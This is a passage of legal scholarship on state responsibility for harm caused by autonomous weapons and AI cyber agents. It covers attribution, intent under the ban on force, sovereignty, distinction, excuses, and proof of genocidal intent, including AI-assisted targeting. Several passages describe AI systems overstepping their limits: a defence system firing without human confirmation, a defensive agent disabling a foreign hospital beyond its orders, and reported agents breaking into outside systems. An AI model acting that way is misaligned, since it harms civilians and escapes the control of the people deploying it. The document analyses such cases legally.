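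International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) gives causation a central role in responsibility for AI-enabled cyber operations. It distinguishes whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct from whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Gaeta could accept much of this, because proving the breach of a particular duty may require showing that the state's conduct caused damage.

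### When the system itself departs from its orders

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines an army base guarded by an automated defence system. Villagers carrying machetes flee from an armed group and approach the base in the dark. They do not respond to lights and audio warnings, and a fully autonomous version of the system fires on them without anyone confirming the target. Pacholska attributes the attack to the state through the commander, who is an organ of the state and chose to use the system. A claimant would not need to prove that the commander was culpable or physically caused the deaths.

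On this reading of the present law, the state would also be responsible for using an agent that departed from its orders. Pacholska nevertheless proposes another basis for state responsibility for weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. No such weapons existed in 2022. Such a weapon might pass its legal review and then malfunction in conditions just like those of its tests. Pacholska thinks it would be unfair for the commander to face military justice then, and would therefore treat the weapon itself as an agent of the state, much like an organ under Article 4.

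The proposal draws on a 1949 opinion in which the ICJ defined an agent of the United Nations very broadly, as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska sees nothing in this definition that would exclude an object, but says the weapon would not gain rights or moral agency. Gaeta discusses a similar idea for cyber operations, from a 2013 paper by Alessandro Guarino, that states could mark their software agents with mandatory signatures in the code.

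Extending "any person" to any object is a large step, and Pacholska presents it as a change to the law. According to a critique on Verfassungsblog, supporters of the idea show only that the Articles do not forbid it and find no positive basis for it. The concern about fairness seems overstated, because attributing a commander's decision to the state does not make the commander guilty of an offence. A military prosecutor would still have to prove that separately.

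If the system were a state agent, Article 7 might apply to it as it does to a disobedient officer. Boutin also mentions Article 7 as a possible rule for highly autonomous systems. As written, it does not fit them, because it covers an "organ, person or entity" acting in an official capacity. Verfassungsblog concludes that in practice this means the commander who approved the system's use. Gaeta adds that Boutin cannot combine Article 7 with Article 8, because Article 7 applies only to conduct attributable under Articles 4 to 6.

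But there may be no need to stretch Article 7. When an officer fires a missile that veers off course, the officer's conduct is the state's, so lawyers do not discuss whether the missile exceeded its authority. Article 4 is enough in case B because the officers were acting within their authority when they started the agent.

The purpose of Article 7 still supports this result. In 1898, Spain's government defended the rule by pointing out that there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. A state that could disown its software's unexpected actions would have a similar excuse, and outsiders would find it even harder to check. It would also be odd if a state were responsible for a soldier who disobeyed an order but not for using a program that departed from its instructions.

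Attribution is weakest when a state acts through a private group. If a hacker group's AI agent goes beyond what the government asked for, Article 7 does not apply, and Article 8 may not cover the additional acts. A government that wants to be able to deny an operation therefore has a reason to use such a group, and the group's use of an autonomous agent makes the denial more plausible. The victim might have to argue that the state breached a duty of its own. The commentary gives the example of private individuals who seize an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

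### From attribution to breach in cases A and B

In case A, the army that launched the munition is an organ of the state, so the strike on the bus is attributable to the state under Article 4, whether or not the commander knew about the 1 per cent error rate. In a war between parties to Additional Protocol I, the claimant could also rely on Article 91, which makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Some scholars think this covers even what soldiers do in a private capacity.

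Attribution is just as secure in case B if the cyber command ran the agent, although the hospital's government would first have to identify who carried out the operation. If a contractor ran it, attribution depends on whether the company had public powers or acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In case C, a company was testing its own agent and acted for no state, so the victim has no claim against a state under these rules unless a government later adopts what the agent did.

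A state that cannot contest attribution may plead force majeure, an excuse for events beyond its control that make it materially impossible to comply with a duty. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually accept this plea for a simple mechanical malfunction, but distinguishes such a malfunction from a design flaw. Gaeta doubts that an unintended engagement by an autonomous weapon could easily meet the plea's strict conditions. The plea looks particularly weak in case A if the army had measured the munition's error rate before using it.

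The harder issue is whether the state breached a duty. Gaeta and Pacholska would both attribute the strike on the bus to the state, but they could disagree about whether the state was responsible. Gaeta holds that a state still breaches the rule against attacking civilians when it does so by an honest and reasonable mistake, while Pacholska finds it defensible to say that there is no breach.

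## Which duties of states depend on intent

Attribution makes the strike on the bus in case A an act of the state, but the state is responsible only if the strike also breached a duty. Whether an accident can breach a duty depends on the rule, and the International Law Commission's commentary to Article 2 sets no presumption for or against requiring fault. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt 2020) applies this to cyber operations. Some rules, such as the ban on genocide, expressly include a mental element. Others don't mention one but may still imply it, so a lawyer has to check each rule separately.

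A state can intend the harm it causes through an autonomous system. Schmitt calls the idea that using such a system shows a lack of intent a red herring, since people program these systems and decide to use them. A state that sends an AI agent to destroy a power station intends the destruction, whatever steps the agent chooses. Intent is harder to assign when the system does something that nobody acting for the state wanted.

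### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another and does not mention a state of mind. Buchan reads it as a rule about effects, which a state can breach with any weapon, including software, that harms people, property or infrastructure. A growing number of states accept that crippling a network also counts if the damage is comparable to that of a conventional attack. Sending troops, aircraft or code into another state is not enough by itself. Buchan would also exclude minor harm, though other scholars think the ban covers it. On this definition, an agent that shuts down a hospital for a week may have used force, while one that only looks around the hospital's network has not.

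Most writers on the subject also require intent, but they can mean different things by it. Buchan distinguishes three meanings. The table shows what follows in three cases. In the first, state X launches an armed drone at a target in state Y, but it hits the wrong house in Y. In the second, the drone strays over a border and hits a village in state Z. In the third, X never meant to launch anything, but a malfunction sends a missile into Y.

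| Version | What X must intend | Wrong house in Y | Village in Z | Accidental launch into Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific intent | Force against the particular target it hits | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Hostile intent | Force against the state it hits | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| General intent | Force against someone | Breach | Breach | No breach |

Most writers who have looked closely at the issue think a breach of Article 2(4) requires hostile intent. On that view, Z has no claim under the article, even if the drone has killed half the village.

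Case B is harder to classify because a defensive agent may or may not have had orders to use force. If the state wanted its agent to destroy the intruder's machines, general intent would also cover the hospital outage. If the state wanted the agent only to block the intruder's traffic, none of the three versions of intent would cover it. Whether the outage is a breach could therefore depend on how aggressive the original order was.

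### The arguments for hostile intent

In separate books, Olivier Corten, Christian Henderson and Erin Pobjie interpret the ban on the use of force as requiring intent. Corten argues that using force "against" a state presupposes wanting to make that state do or not do something. The other arguments draw on related rules, and Buchan rejects them all.

One argument that the UN Charter's ban on force depends on intent is historical. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", which implies a hostile purpose, and Pobjie sees the Charter's ban as in many ways a continuation of the Pact. Buchan replies that the Charter is worded more broadly and has a different aim. The phrase "absolute all-inclusive prohibition" appears in the Charter's drafting records.

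Henderson treats force as a specific form of intervention in another state's affairs. Intervention requires coercion, and Henderson thinks "unintentional coercion" is a misnomer. Buchan thinks the two rules now differ, with the rule on intervention prohibiting coercion and the rule on force prohibiting violence. Pobjie concedes part of this point, because she thinks the ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* leaves unclear whether force always has to be coercive.

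Pobjie also relies on the Charter's ban on threats, which appears in the same sentence as its ban on the use of force. A threat requires an intention to coerce, so perhaps the use of force does too. This seems the weakest of the arguments, because a threat works through what it communicates and is therefore difficult to make by accident, while a bomb can cause damage that nobody intended.

The argument from state practice that Article 2(4) requires hostile intent is harder to dismiss. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew had an outdated map. China complained of a gross violation of its sovereignty and of the treaty on diplomatic relations, but it did not specifically invoke Article 2(4). Henderson infers that the article did not apply because the United States had no hostile intent towards China.

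Buchan reads the same debate differently. China said that the United States had "attacked" the embassy and that this was unlawful "whether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq said that it violated the UN Charter. These states could have meant that a general intent to use force was enough. They could also have meant that the United States had been negligent, since the embassy had moved in 1996 and officials had reviewed the map twice after that. Buchan thinks they most likely considered fault irrelevant.

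That claim goes further than the evidence allows. The aircrew meant to destroy the building at those coordinates, so the bombing is not evidence of whether a state breaches Article 2(4) when it does not mean to use force at all. It is evidence against a requirement of hostile intent, at least if Russia and Iraq had Article 2(4) in mind.

Cameroon accused Nigeria before the ICJ of using force by sending troops into the disputed Bakassi peninsula. Nigeria pleaded an "honest belief" that the land was its own, or at worst a "reasonable mistake". The Court could have settled part of the question about intent, but in 2002 it awarded the peninsula to Cameroon and found it unnecessary to decide whether Nigeria had breached Article 2(4).

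### Causation in place of intent

Buchan finds better evidence in governments' published statements on cyber operations. None of these statements makes intent or negligence a condition of a breach. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to effects that are "expected".

International Law Blog describes the trend more cautiously, as a gradual shift towards judging operations by their effects. This caution seems right, because a government that does not mention intent has not necessarily rejected it. In 2012 the United States listed intent as a factor to weigh, though not as a precondition.

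Requiring intent would also create practical problems. A state would escape the ban whenever its air defence system misidentified an aircraft, or a cyber tool built to guard its own network malfunctioned and attacked another network. The victim would have to prove what the government intended, and the lawyer Ian Brownlie described the search for a state's aggressive intent as "something of a chimera".

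To keep states from being liable for everything that follows from their actions, Buchan requires them to have caused the harm both in fact and in law. The factual link is easy to show when the state deployed the system, though it fails if several states independently did enough to cause the same harm. The legal test then excludes harm that is too remote. Courts and governments have measured remoteness in different ways:

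- The ICJ has required a "sufficiently direct" link, which would exclude much of the damage when malware spreads from network to network.
- The United States asks whether an operation "proximately" results in the harm, a looser test but a vague one.
- Australia, New Zealand and the African Union look to what was expected.

Buchan prefers the last of these and asks what a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen. A state that flies a surveillance drone into a forecast storm has used force if the drone crashes into a foreign village, but not if the forecast was good and the drone met freak weather. A hacker's interference breaks the chain of causation only if the state could not reasonably have foreseen it. A state that deploys a system without reasonable confidence in how it will behave is responsible for nearly everything the system then does, including attacks it learned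 to carry out for itself.

Buchan argues that this is not a negligence test, because a state that took every reasonable precaution is still responsible for harm it should have foreseen. In one example, a state plants a virus in a nuclear facility's isolated network and takes care to confine it there, but a technician accidentally lets it out. The state is responsible because viruses are known to escape. But in other examples, good testing makes the harm unforeseeable. If a state's system passed comprehensive tests to industry standards and resisted earlier attempts to trick it, the state is not responsible when a later attempt succeeds. Careful states will therefore often avoid responsibility, which makes the test closer to negligence than it first appears.

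It is also unclear how likely the harm has to be. Suppose that the army in case A fights close to a neutral country, and that one misidentification in ten would land across the border. The risk is then 0.1 per cent for each engagement, and 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent, over 300 engagements. A reasonable state would foresee that this might happen but would not expect it. Buchan sometimes writes of effects that "would" occur and sometimes of the "potential" for them, and the outcome in this example depends on which wording applies.

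Adding up the risks of all 300 launches is fairer to a state than to a commander, because the state chose the whole campaign, while a commander on trial may have ordered only one launch.

### Missiles and airliners

In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan during routine maintenance. It came down near the town of Mian Channu, damaging some property but killing nobody. India blamed a technical malfunction, expressed regret, and later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Pakistan protested the violation of its airspace and asked for a joint investigation.

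None of the three versions of intent covers this launch. Under the causation test, a reasonable state would probably foresee that careless work on a live missile could launch it, but the damage may have been too slight to count as force. Pakistan's choice of complaint is therefore consistent with both theories. Buchan notes that states often prefer to settle genuine accidents through diplomacy.

The theories would give different answers if the missile had hit a school. Those who require intent would have to say that India had not used force against Pakistan, which seems hard to accept. But Pakistan would still have had a claim for the violation of its sovereignty, so by invoking Article 2(4) it would mainly have been accusing India of something much more serious, which might not have helped, since both states have nuclear weapons.

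The shooting down of an airliner is a different kind of accident because someone decides to fire. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an Iranian fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. The crew intended to use force against Iran, so hostile and general intent were present and only specific intent was missing. In 2020 Iranian air defences mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a hostile missile and shot it down near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had no hostile intent towards Ukraine. It would be odd if the ban protected the first airliner and not the second merely because the *Vincennes* had mistaken its target for another Iranian aircraft.

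Iran took the 1988 case to the ICJ, arguing that the attack was deliberate and that, even if it was a mistake, it involved "gross negligence and recklessness". Buchan takes this as some support for a negligence standard. But Iran added that a mistake would not have made the act "any less unlawful", which sounds closer to a standard that requires no fault at all. Iran and the United States settled in 1996, before the Court ruled.

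### Armed attack and self-defence

A state that suffers an "armed attack" may use force in self-defence. The ICJ held in the Nicaragua case that an operation's "scale and effects" determine whether it counts as an armed attack, as International Law Blog recounts. The court's 2003 judgment in the Oil Platforms case seems to add a mental element.

The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, partly in response to a missile that hit a US-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters. The Court reasoned that the missile, launched from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that particular ship and had been programmed to hit some target in the area. It found no evidence that mines in the Gulf were aimed specifically at the United States.

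This passage is more plausibly about which state was attacked than about which object was targeted. Iran was at war with Iraq at the time, and the Court wanted to know whether the United States was the state under attack. A state could still use the passage to argue that a munition that searches an area for anything resembling a radar cannot carry out an armed attack, because it is never aimed at a particular object. But a weapon sent into a country to hit whatever it finds there is aimed at that country.

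On the narrower reading, the hospital's government in case B could not respond with force, because nobody aimed the agent at its country. It could still claim reparation if Article 2(4) does not require intent. Requiring hostile intent for an armed attack but not for an unlawful use of force seems sensible, since a state harmed by a malfunction could then claim reparation without gaining legal grounds for war.

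An AI system can also make the opposite mistake and use force to defend its state against an attack that never happened. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the view that a reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence would excuse the use of force. Schmitt, who edited the manual, notes that the *Oil Platforms* judgment appears to contradict this view. The Court described the requirement of necessity as strict and objective, and left states no discretion in judging whether they have met it.

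### Non-intervention

The rule against intervention prohibits a state from coercing another in matters that the other may decide freely, such as its elections or foreign policy. The Netherlands says that the goal must be to change the target state's behaviour. Schmitt infers that the rule implies intent, and illustrates this with ransomware that paralyses a country's only international port. The attacking state has intervened if it wants to force the country to ship its goods through the attacker's own logistics network, but not if it only wants money.

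Accidents therefore fall outside the rule. In another of Schmitt's examples, a state uses an autonomous tool to steal vaccine research during a pandemic, and the laboratories shut down to check their data. The shutdown delays the vaccine and so affects the pandemic response, which is a matter for each state to decide, but the state that stole the research did not want the delay. Likewise, the state in case B wanted to stop an intrusion and was not trying to influence any policy of the government of the hospital's country.

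Australia's definition might allow a different result because it describes coercive means as those that "effectively deprive" a state of control over sovereign matters, without mentioning a goal. A claimant could argue that only the effect counts. But if the rule against coercion applied to accidents, it would cover many ordinary mishaps between neighbouring states.

### Sovereignty

Respect for another state's sovereignty is the duty that a malfunctioning cyber agent is most likely to breach. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) considers a state's defensive AI model that interferes with another state's sovereignty without its deployers' knowledge, which is essentially case B. The analysis lists several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and notes that these have so far involved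 companies, or companies and governments. It examines states' published positions on cyberspace to see whether the duty includes intent or any other subjective element.

France's position suggests that the duty to respect another state's sovereignty does not depend on intent. France, as quoted by Schmitt, treats any effects that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means as a breach of sovereignty. Schmitt also concludes that intent is not an element of the duty. If a state uses an autonomous tool to map a foreign network and the tool unexpectedly damages the network, the state has violated the other state's sovereignty, even though spying alone would generally have been lawful.

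The outcome then depends on the damage. Physical harm that is more than trivial is enough for a breach. On the prevailing view, a permanent loss of function or damage that requires new parts is also enough. If the hospital in case B had to replace its servers, its government has a good claim. If the staff restarted them an hour later, France would still see a breach, but many other states might not. An operation can also be a breach without causing damage if it interferes with an inherently governmental function. Ordinary care in a private hospital is probably not such a function, although managing a pandemic might be.

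A bigger obstacle is that not every state accepts the duty. In 2018 the United Kingdom's Attorney General said that no specific ban on cyber operations follows from the general principle of sovereignty. Kułaga (2024), in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, sorts governments' views into three models, one of which treats sovereignty as "only a principle". Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, attributes the disagreement to competing interests, since a binding rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own operations abroad. Against a state that takes the British view, the hospital's government would have to rely on the ban on force or the ban on intervention, and intent would matter again.

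### Mistaken attacks on civilians

In armed conflict, the principle of distinction forbids armies to direct attacks against civilians. Gaeta and Pacholska disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the principle.

The text of Additional Protocol I supports Gaeta's stricter view. It bans attacks on civilians and adds "wilfully" only when it defines the grave breach. This suggests that the basic rule does not depend on a state of mind. A counterargument is that "directing" an attack against civilians already implies some intent.

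Pacholska finds modest support for that reply in practice. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies to rule on state responsibility for IHL violations, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. It did not hold Eritrea responsible for that damage, because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the UK High Court, in a case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks", though the remark may not have been necessary to its decision. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also read intent into the rule.

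Armies sometimes pay victims' families without admitting liability, and some scholars also infer from this that honest mistakes are lawful. Pacholska calls this argument feeble, since armies pay in the same way for obvious violations.

Even on the more lenient view, the state must have done everything feasible to verify the target. Pacholska illustrates this with two versions of the example in which villagers with machetes approach a guarded base at night. In one, the defence system flags them as a threat, human sentries look and agree, and the commander authorises fire. If nothing more was feasible, the attack is tragic but does not breach the law. In the other, the system fires without anyone checking, which breaches both the principle of distinction and the separate duty to take precautions. It makes no legal difference whether the wrong information came from the software or the sentries.

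Case A resembles the second version if an operator could have watched the munition's camera and called off the attack. If the munition cannot communicate after launch, the army has to check beforehand, for example by studying bus routes and limiting the search area. Failing to take such steps breaches the duty of precaution, whatever the commander intended. A claim based on that breach is probably the safest one for the victims' government.

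It is also doubtful that the strike on the bus was a mistake in the usual sense. A soldier who mistakes a bus for a tank has a false belief about the bus, but the commander in case A had no belief about it. The error looks more like a technical failure, which lawyers have traditionally not treated as a breach of IHL. Pacholska warns against treating every malfunction of military AI this way. The warning seems especially relevant when the army measured the error rate and decided to accept it.

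The table brings these duties together.

| Rule | Mental element | Who disagrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on force | None, but the harm must be reasonably foreseeable (Buchan) | Corten, Henderson and Pobjie require intent | Case B: breach if the outage was serious and foreseeable; none if hostile intent is required |
| Armed attack | Probably aimed at the victim state (Oil Platforms) | Those who look only to scale and effects | Case B: probably no right to respond with force |
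| Non-intervention | Intent to coerce (Schmitt) | Australia's definition may focus on effects | Case B: no breach |
| Sovereignty | None (Schmitt) | The United Kingdom denies that the rule exists | Case B: breach if the damage is lasting |
| Distinction | Disputed | Gaeta requires no fault; Pacholska would allow for a reasonable mistake | Case A: breach for Gaeta; otherwise it depends on the checks |
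| Precautions | None, but only feasible steps are required | Dispute is mainly over what is feasible | Case A: breach if the army skipped a feasible check |

### Honest mistake as a general excuse

A state that breaches a duty unintentionally may still try to excuse the breach. The scholar Marko Milanovic has observed that human rights law and international humanitarian law sometimes exonerate a state that made an "honest and reasonable" mistake. If this were a general principle, fault would matter even under rules that do not mention it.

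Schmitt opposes that step, arguing that a mistake should help a state only if the rule requires intent and the mistake shows that intent was absent. If mistakes helped states more broadly, victims would bear the loss from someone else's error, because a state owes reparation only for a wrongful act. Schmitt adds that the less control a state has over an operation, the more logical it is for that state to bear the risk. This is a good answer to a government that defends itself by saying its own software was unpredictable.

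The state in case B might also argue that it was taking a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop violating its rights. This could excuse what the agent did to the state behind the intrusion, but not what it did to the hospital's state, which had done nothing wrong. If the agent blamed the wrong state for the intrusion, the excuse would probably fail altogether. The International Law Commission held that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, and most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts agreed.

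A plea of necessity is more promising, because it can excuse harm to an innocent state. Schmitt explains that the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The first condition might be met if the intrusion was about to black out the country. The second is hard to meet when the other state has lost a hospital.

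### Force majeure

Under Article 23 of the ILC Articles, force majeure requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event. A storm that blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace is a typical example. The plea fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if the state assumed the risk of it.

In case A, the army faces another difficulty besides the measured error rate. Compliance was possible, because the army could have avoided hitting the bus by using another weapon or none. India's missile would also be a poor candidate, because India itself traced the launch to officers who had not followed procedure.

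A state probably does not assume the risk of what a learning system does merely by deploying it. Under the commentary to Article 23, the assumption of risk has to be unequivocal and directed towards those to whom the state owes the duty. A public promise to answer for everything the system does would be much better evidence that the state had assumed the risk.

The exception for a state's own conduct is also narrower than it looks. According to the commentary, a state may still rely on force majeure if it contributed to the situation unwittingly and in good faith, by doing something that proved unwise only in hindsight. A state whose well-protected agent was hacked in a wholly new way might therefore succeed. The plea will become less plausible as similar incidents accumulate, because each one makes the next easier to foresee.

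Even if a state successfully pleads an excuse, Article 27 leaves open whether it must compensate the victim for material loss. An excuse therefore harms the victim less than a finding of no breach, which offers no comparable chance of compensation.

### Good faith and reasonableness

The law could require a state to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, a middle ground between liability for every error and liability only for intended harm. Courts and military manuals already judge attacks in war by a similar standard, based on what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes much the same approach to mistaken self-defence.

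The standard needs some adjustment for a system that decides by itself to use force, because there may be no person who held any belief when the system fired. Reasonableness then depends on the conduct of the people who built, tested and deployed it. They would have to show that they used good training data, tested the system in realistic conditions, protected it against tampering, and took it out of service after a serious error. It seems fair to place the burden of proof on the state, because it holds the records.

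A stricter version would require a state to have very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers try to subvert it, and test it against other autonomous systems. These extra checks are most justified where a mistake could start a war. In case B, they might have revealed that the agent did not distinguish an intruder's server from a hospital's. A state that had skipped them could not then plead a reasonable mistake, although it never intended to harm the hospital.

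## How courts and governments infer intent from evidence

A government whose cyber agent has disabled a foreign hospital will probably deny intending the harm. Officials rarely confess to an unlawful aim or put one in writing, so judges and other governments nearly always have to infer intent, much as criminal courts do.

The ICJ has a strict test for inferring a state's intent to commit genocide, while governments use much looser methods when they accuse one another of cyber operations.

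### The only reasonable inference

Genocide requires the special intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part, so killing thousands of its members is not genocide if the killers wanted only to drive the group off its land.

According to the online law journal Just Security, a claimant can prove genocidal intent through direct evidence of a plan or through a pattern of conduct. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the ICJ held that a pattern of conduct proves intent only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent". The evidence also had to be "fully conclusive". Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that Bosnia met the standard only for the massacre at Srebrenica. The Court did not attribute the acts of the Bosnian Serb forces who carried out the massacre to Serbia, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the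 genocide.

Read literally, the 2007 wording is almost impossible to satisfy, because nearly any conduct has another possible explanation. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, Croatia asked the Court to use a formula from the Yugoslavia tribunal, under which genocidal intent has to be the only *reasonable* inference. Serbia replied that the two formulas meant the same thing. The International Court of Justice (2015) agreed, explaining that reasonableness had been implicit in its test. It added that the scale of the acts matters when there is no direct proof, because isolated acts will seldom prove an intent to destroy a group.

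The International Court of Justice rejected both Croatia's claim and Serbia's counter-claim in that case. The counter-claim concerned Operation Storm, Croatia's 1995 offensive against Serb-held territory. The Court accepted that Serbs had suffered serious bodily or mental harm, but it did not find special intent in the pattern of conduct or in the transcript of a meeting at Brioni where Croatia's leaders had discussed the offensive.

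### What The Gambia v. Myanmar changed

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. The Court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide (Mann, *After Myanmar*, 2026). *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* lists the Court's main findings of fact: at least 10,000 people killed, about 392 villages wholly or partly destroyed, and more than 700,000 people driven into Bangladesh.

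In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court considered factors including discriminatory laws, hate speech, sexual violence and attacks on children. Soldiers had singled out Rohingya villages, and the authorities had settled other communities where some of the burned villages had stood. Myanmar said it had been fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that those attacks had happened, but found many features of Myanmar's operations inconsistent with an attempt to put down an insurgency.

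In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marko Milanovic concludes that the Court kept both its high standard of proof and its strict rule of inference. At an earlier stage, Myanmar had seemed to argue that any reasonable alternative explanation rules out genocidal intent (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Court settled this point by holding that a state can have several intentions at once. For example, an army may want both to clear a territory and to destroy the people who live there, so proof of the first aim does not exclude the second.

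Klamberg (2026) argues in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that courts now need a method for dealing with alternative explanations. A court should first check whether the evidence supports the alternative, and then whether the alternative excludes genocidal intent.

The judges agreed on the distinction but not on the result. The six dissenters thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of Myanmar's conduct. They also accused the majority of keeping the old test in name while undermining it in practice. Milanovic sees some truth in this accusation, since the majority weighed the evidence more flexibly than the Court had in the Bosnian and Croatian cases. On the whole, though, Milanovic considers the majority's approach legitimate. Cohen and Shany (2026) are more critical and warn in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the new approach makes it hard to tell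 genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

### AI-assisted targeting as evidence of special intent

South Africa's genocide case against Israel, which is still pending, refers to press reports that the Israeli military used AI to select targets in Gaza. According to the reporting summarised in *AI and Dolus Specialis*, a student post from the Fordham International Law Journal, the Lavender system had an error rate of about 10 per cent, staff acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, and the military had loosened its limits on civilian casualties. The Israeli military has denied using an AI system to identify militants and describes its software as a tool for analysts.

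Even if nobody can explain why a model gave one man a high score, someone decided how high a score had to be before the army would attack, and that decision can be proved with ordinary evidence. So the post seems too pessimistic when it argues that the "black box" problem leaves little to infer about the people behind such a system.

Suppose a system scores every adult in a territory by how closely they resemble known fighters, and an army attacks everyone who scores above a threshold. The figures in the table are invented.

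| Threshold | People marked | Fighters | Civilians | Share of fighters among those added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Medium | 20,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| Low | 40,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 5% |

Even at the high threshold, an official who has seen these figures is virtually certain that the army will attack civilians. The commander in case A could say that each launch carried a risk of only 1 per cent, but the official cannot give that answer, because setting the threshold is a single decision that covers the whole list.

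Knowing that civilians will die is different from aiming to destroy their group. A wish to kill fighters fully explains the high threshold. It explains the low threshold much less well, because the last step adds 1,000 fighters and 19,000 civilians. But the army might be indifferent to civilian deaths or want to punish the population. The dissenters in the Myanmar case would probably count either as a reasonable explanation.

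A court would therefore need to consider more than the total. If the army used the high threshold everywhere except in districts where one ethnic group lives, the settings would be evidence of selective targeting, much like the choice of villages in Myanmar. The court would also need to consider whether belonging to the group raised a person's score, and what the people who approved the settings had said about the group.

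Continued use of a system after its errors are known can reveal more about intent than its original setting. For example, analysts might report that the system keeps marking men who merely share a name with a fighter, and that a correction would remove these men without losing any real fighters. An official might postpone the correction for lack of time. But if the official understands the correction, has time to make it and still refuses, the deaths are harder to describe as a side effect, because making the correction would have sacrificed nothing of military value.

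Several innocent explanations could defeat the inference:

- The official never saw the error rate, or relied on a test that did not resemble conditions in the field.
- The official believed that human reviewers would catch the mistakes.
- The supplier had set the threshold, and nobody in the army had reconsidered it.
- The errors fell on all groups alike.

Klamberg's method requires evidence for each of these. An official who had cut review time to 20 seconds could hardly claim to have relied on the reviewers. But proof of mere carelessness excludes special intent, so stronger evidence that the staff were careless weakens the claimants' genocide case, although the same evidence might prove a failure to take precautions.

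The Myanmar precedent is also of limited help with targeting systems. Most of the victims there were already in the soldiers' power, as EJIL: Talk! emphasises, so it was hard to present the killings as attacks on military targets. Targeting systems select people and buildings for attack during hostilities, and each strike normally comes with a claimed military objective. The Court did say that compliance with IHL may be relevant to intent, so an army's records of how it checked targets and estimated civilian deaths could help either side.

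The Fordham post would make proof easier by accepting knowledge in place of purpose. It would be enough that users were substantially certain their system would create conditions destructive to the group. The official who chose the low threshold might then be guilty without proof that he or she wanted to destroy anyone. This would change the law, since Milanovic finds that the Court did not redefine genocidal intent. It would also worsen the problem that worries Cohen and Shany, because it would remove much of what separates genocide from other mass killing.

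### How governments attribute cyber operations

In case B, the hospital's government has to work out who disabled the servers before it can ask why.

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) separates three forms of attribution. Technical attribution uses forensics to establish an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. Political attribution is a public accusation, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution treats the conduct as the state's own under the International Law Commission's rules. A political accusation cannot by itself justify countermeasures, because these require a wrongful act legally attributable to the state they target.

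Investigators might begin with the hospital's servers, where technicians preserve the logs and find out which commands ran and when. They then trace the connections to a rented server abroad. That server may be informative if the same customer account appeared in an earlier operation, but its location proves little because attackers routinely work through machines in other countries.

The technicians next compare the tools with known ones. Shared code suggests the same author, though people also steal, sell and copy code. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted a clue in their malware that falsely pointed to North Korea.

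The choice of targets is the best early evidence of purpose. If the agent stole nothing and demanded no ransom, the operators probably wanted to disrupt something. If every other victim in the same hour was also a relay for one intruder, the operators were probably targeting that intruder, and the harm to the hospital was incidental. Intelligence, such as an intercepted message between two officers, may then connect the operation to a state. Ministers then decide whether to accuse that state publicly.

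Courts use several standards of proof, ranging from evidence that is sufficient unless rebutted to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Outside court there is no agreed standard. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that a state needs more proof to justify a more severe response. Governments describe the threshold in vague terms. The Czech Republic refers to "a sufficient degree of certainty" and Germany to "a sufficient level of confidence". Estonia wants reasonable but not absolute certainty, while Brazil insists that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard.

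The European and Chinese members of the research group could not agree on whether international law sets any minimum level of evidence. The Europeans thought that a state acts at its own risk if it responds to the wrong culprit. The Chinese members wanted a threshold for countermeasures and self-defence, though they were unsure whether anyone could define it.

The United States and the United Kingdom have said that international law does not oblige a state to disclose the evidence behind an attribution. UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, but that norm is voluntary. Governments have good reasons to withhold evidence, because publishing an intercept can reveal how they obtained it, but outsiders then cannot judge whether the attribution was made carefully.

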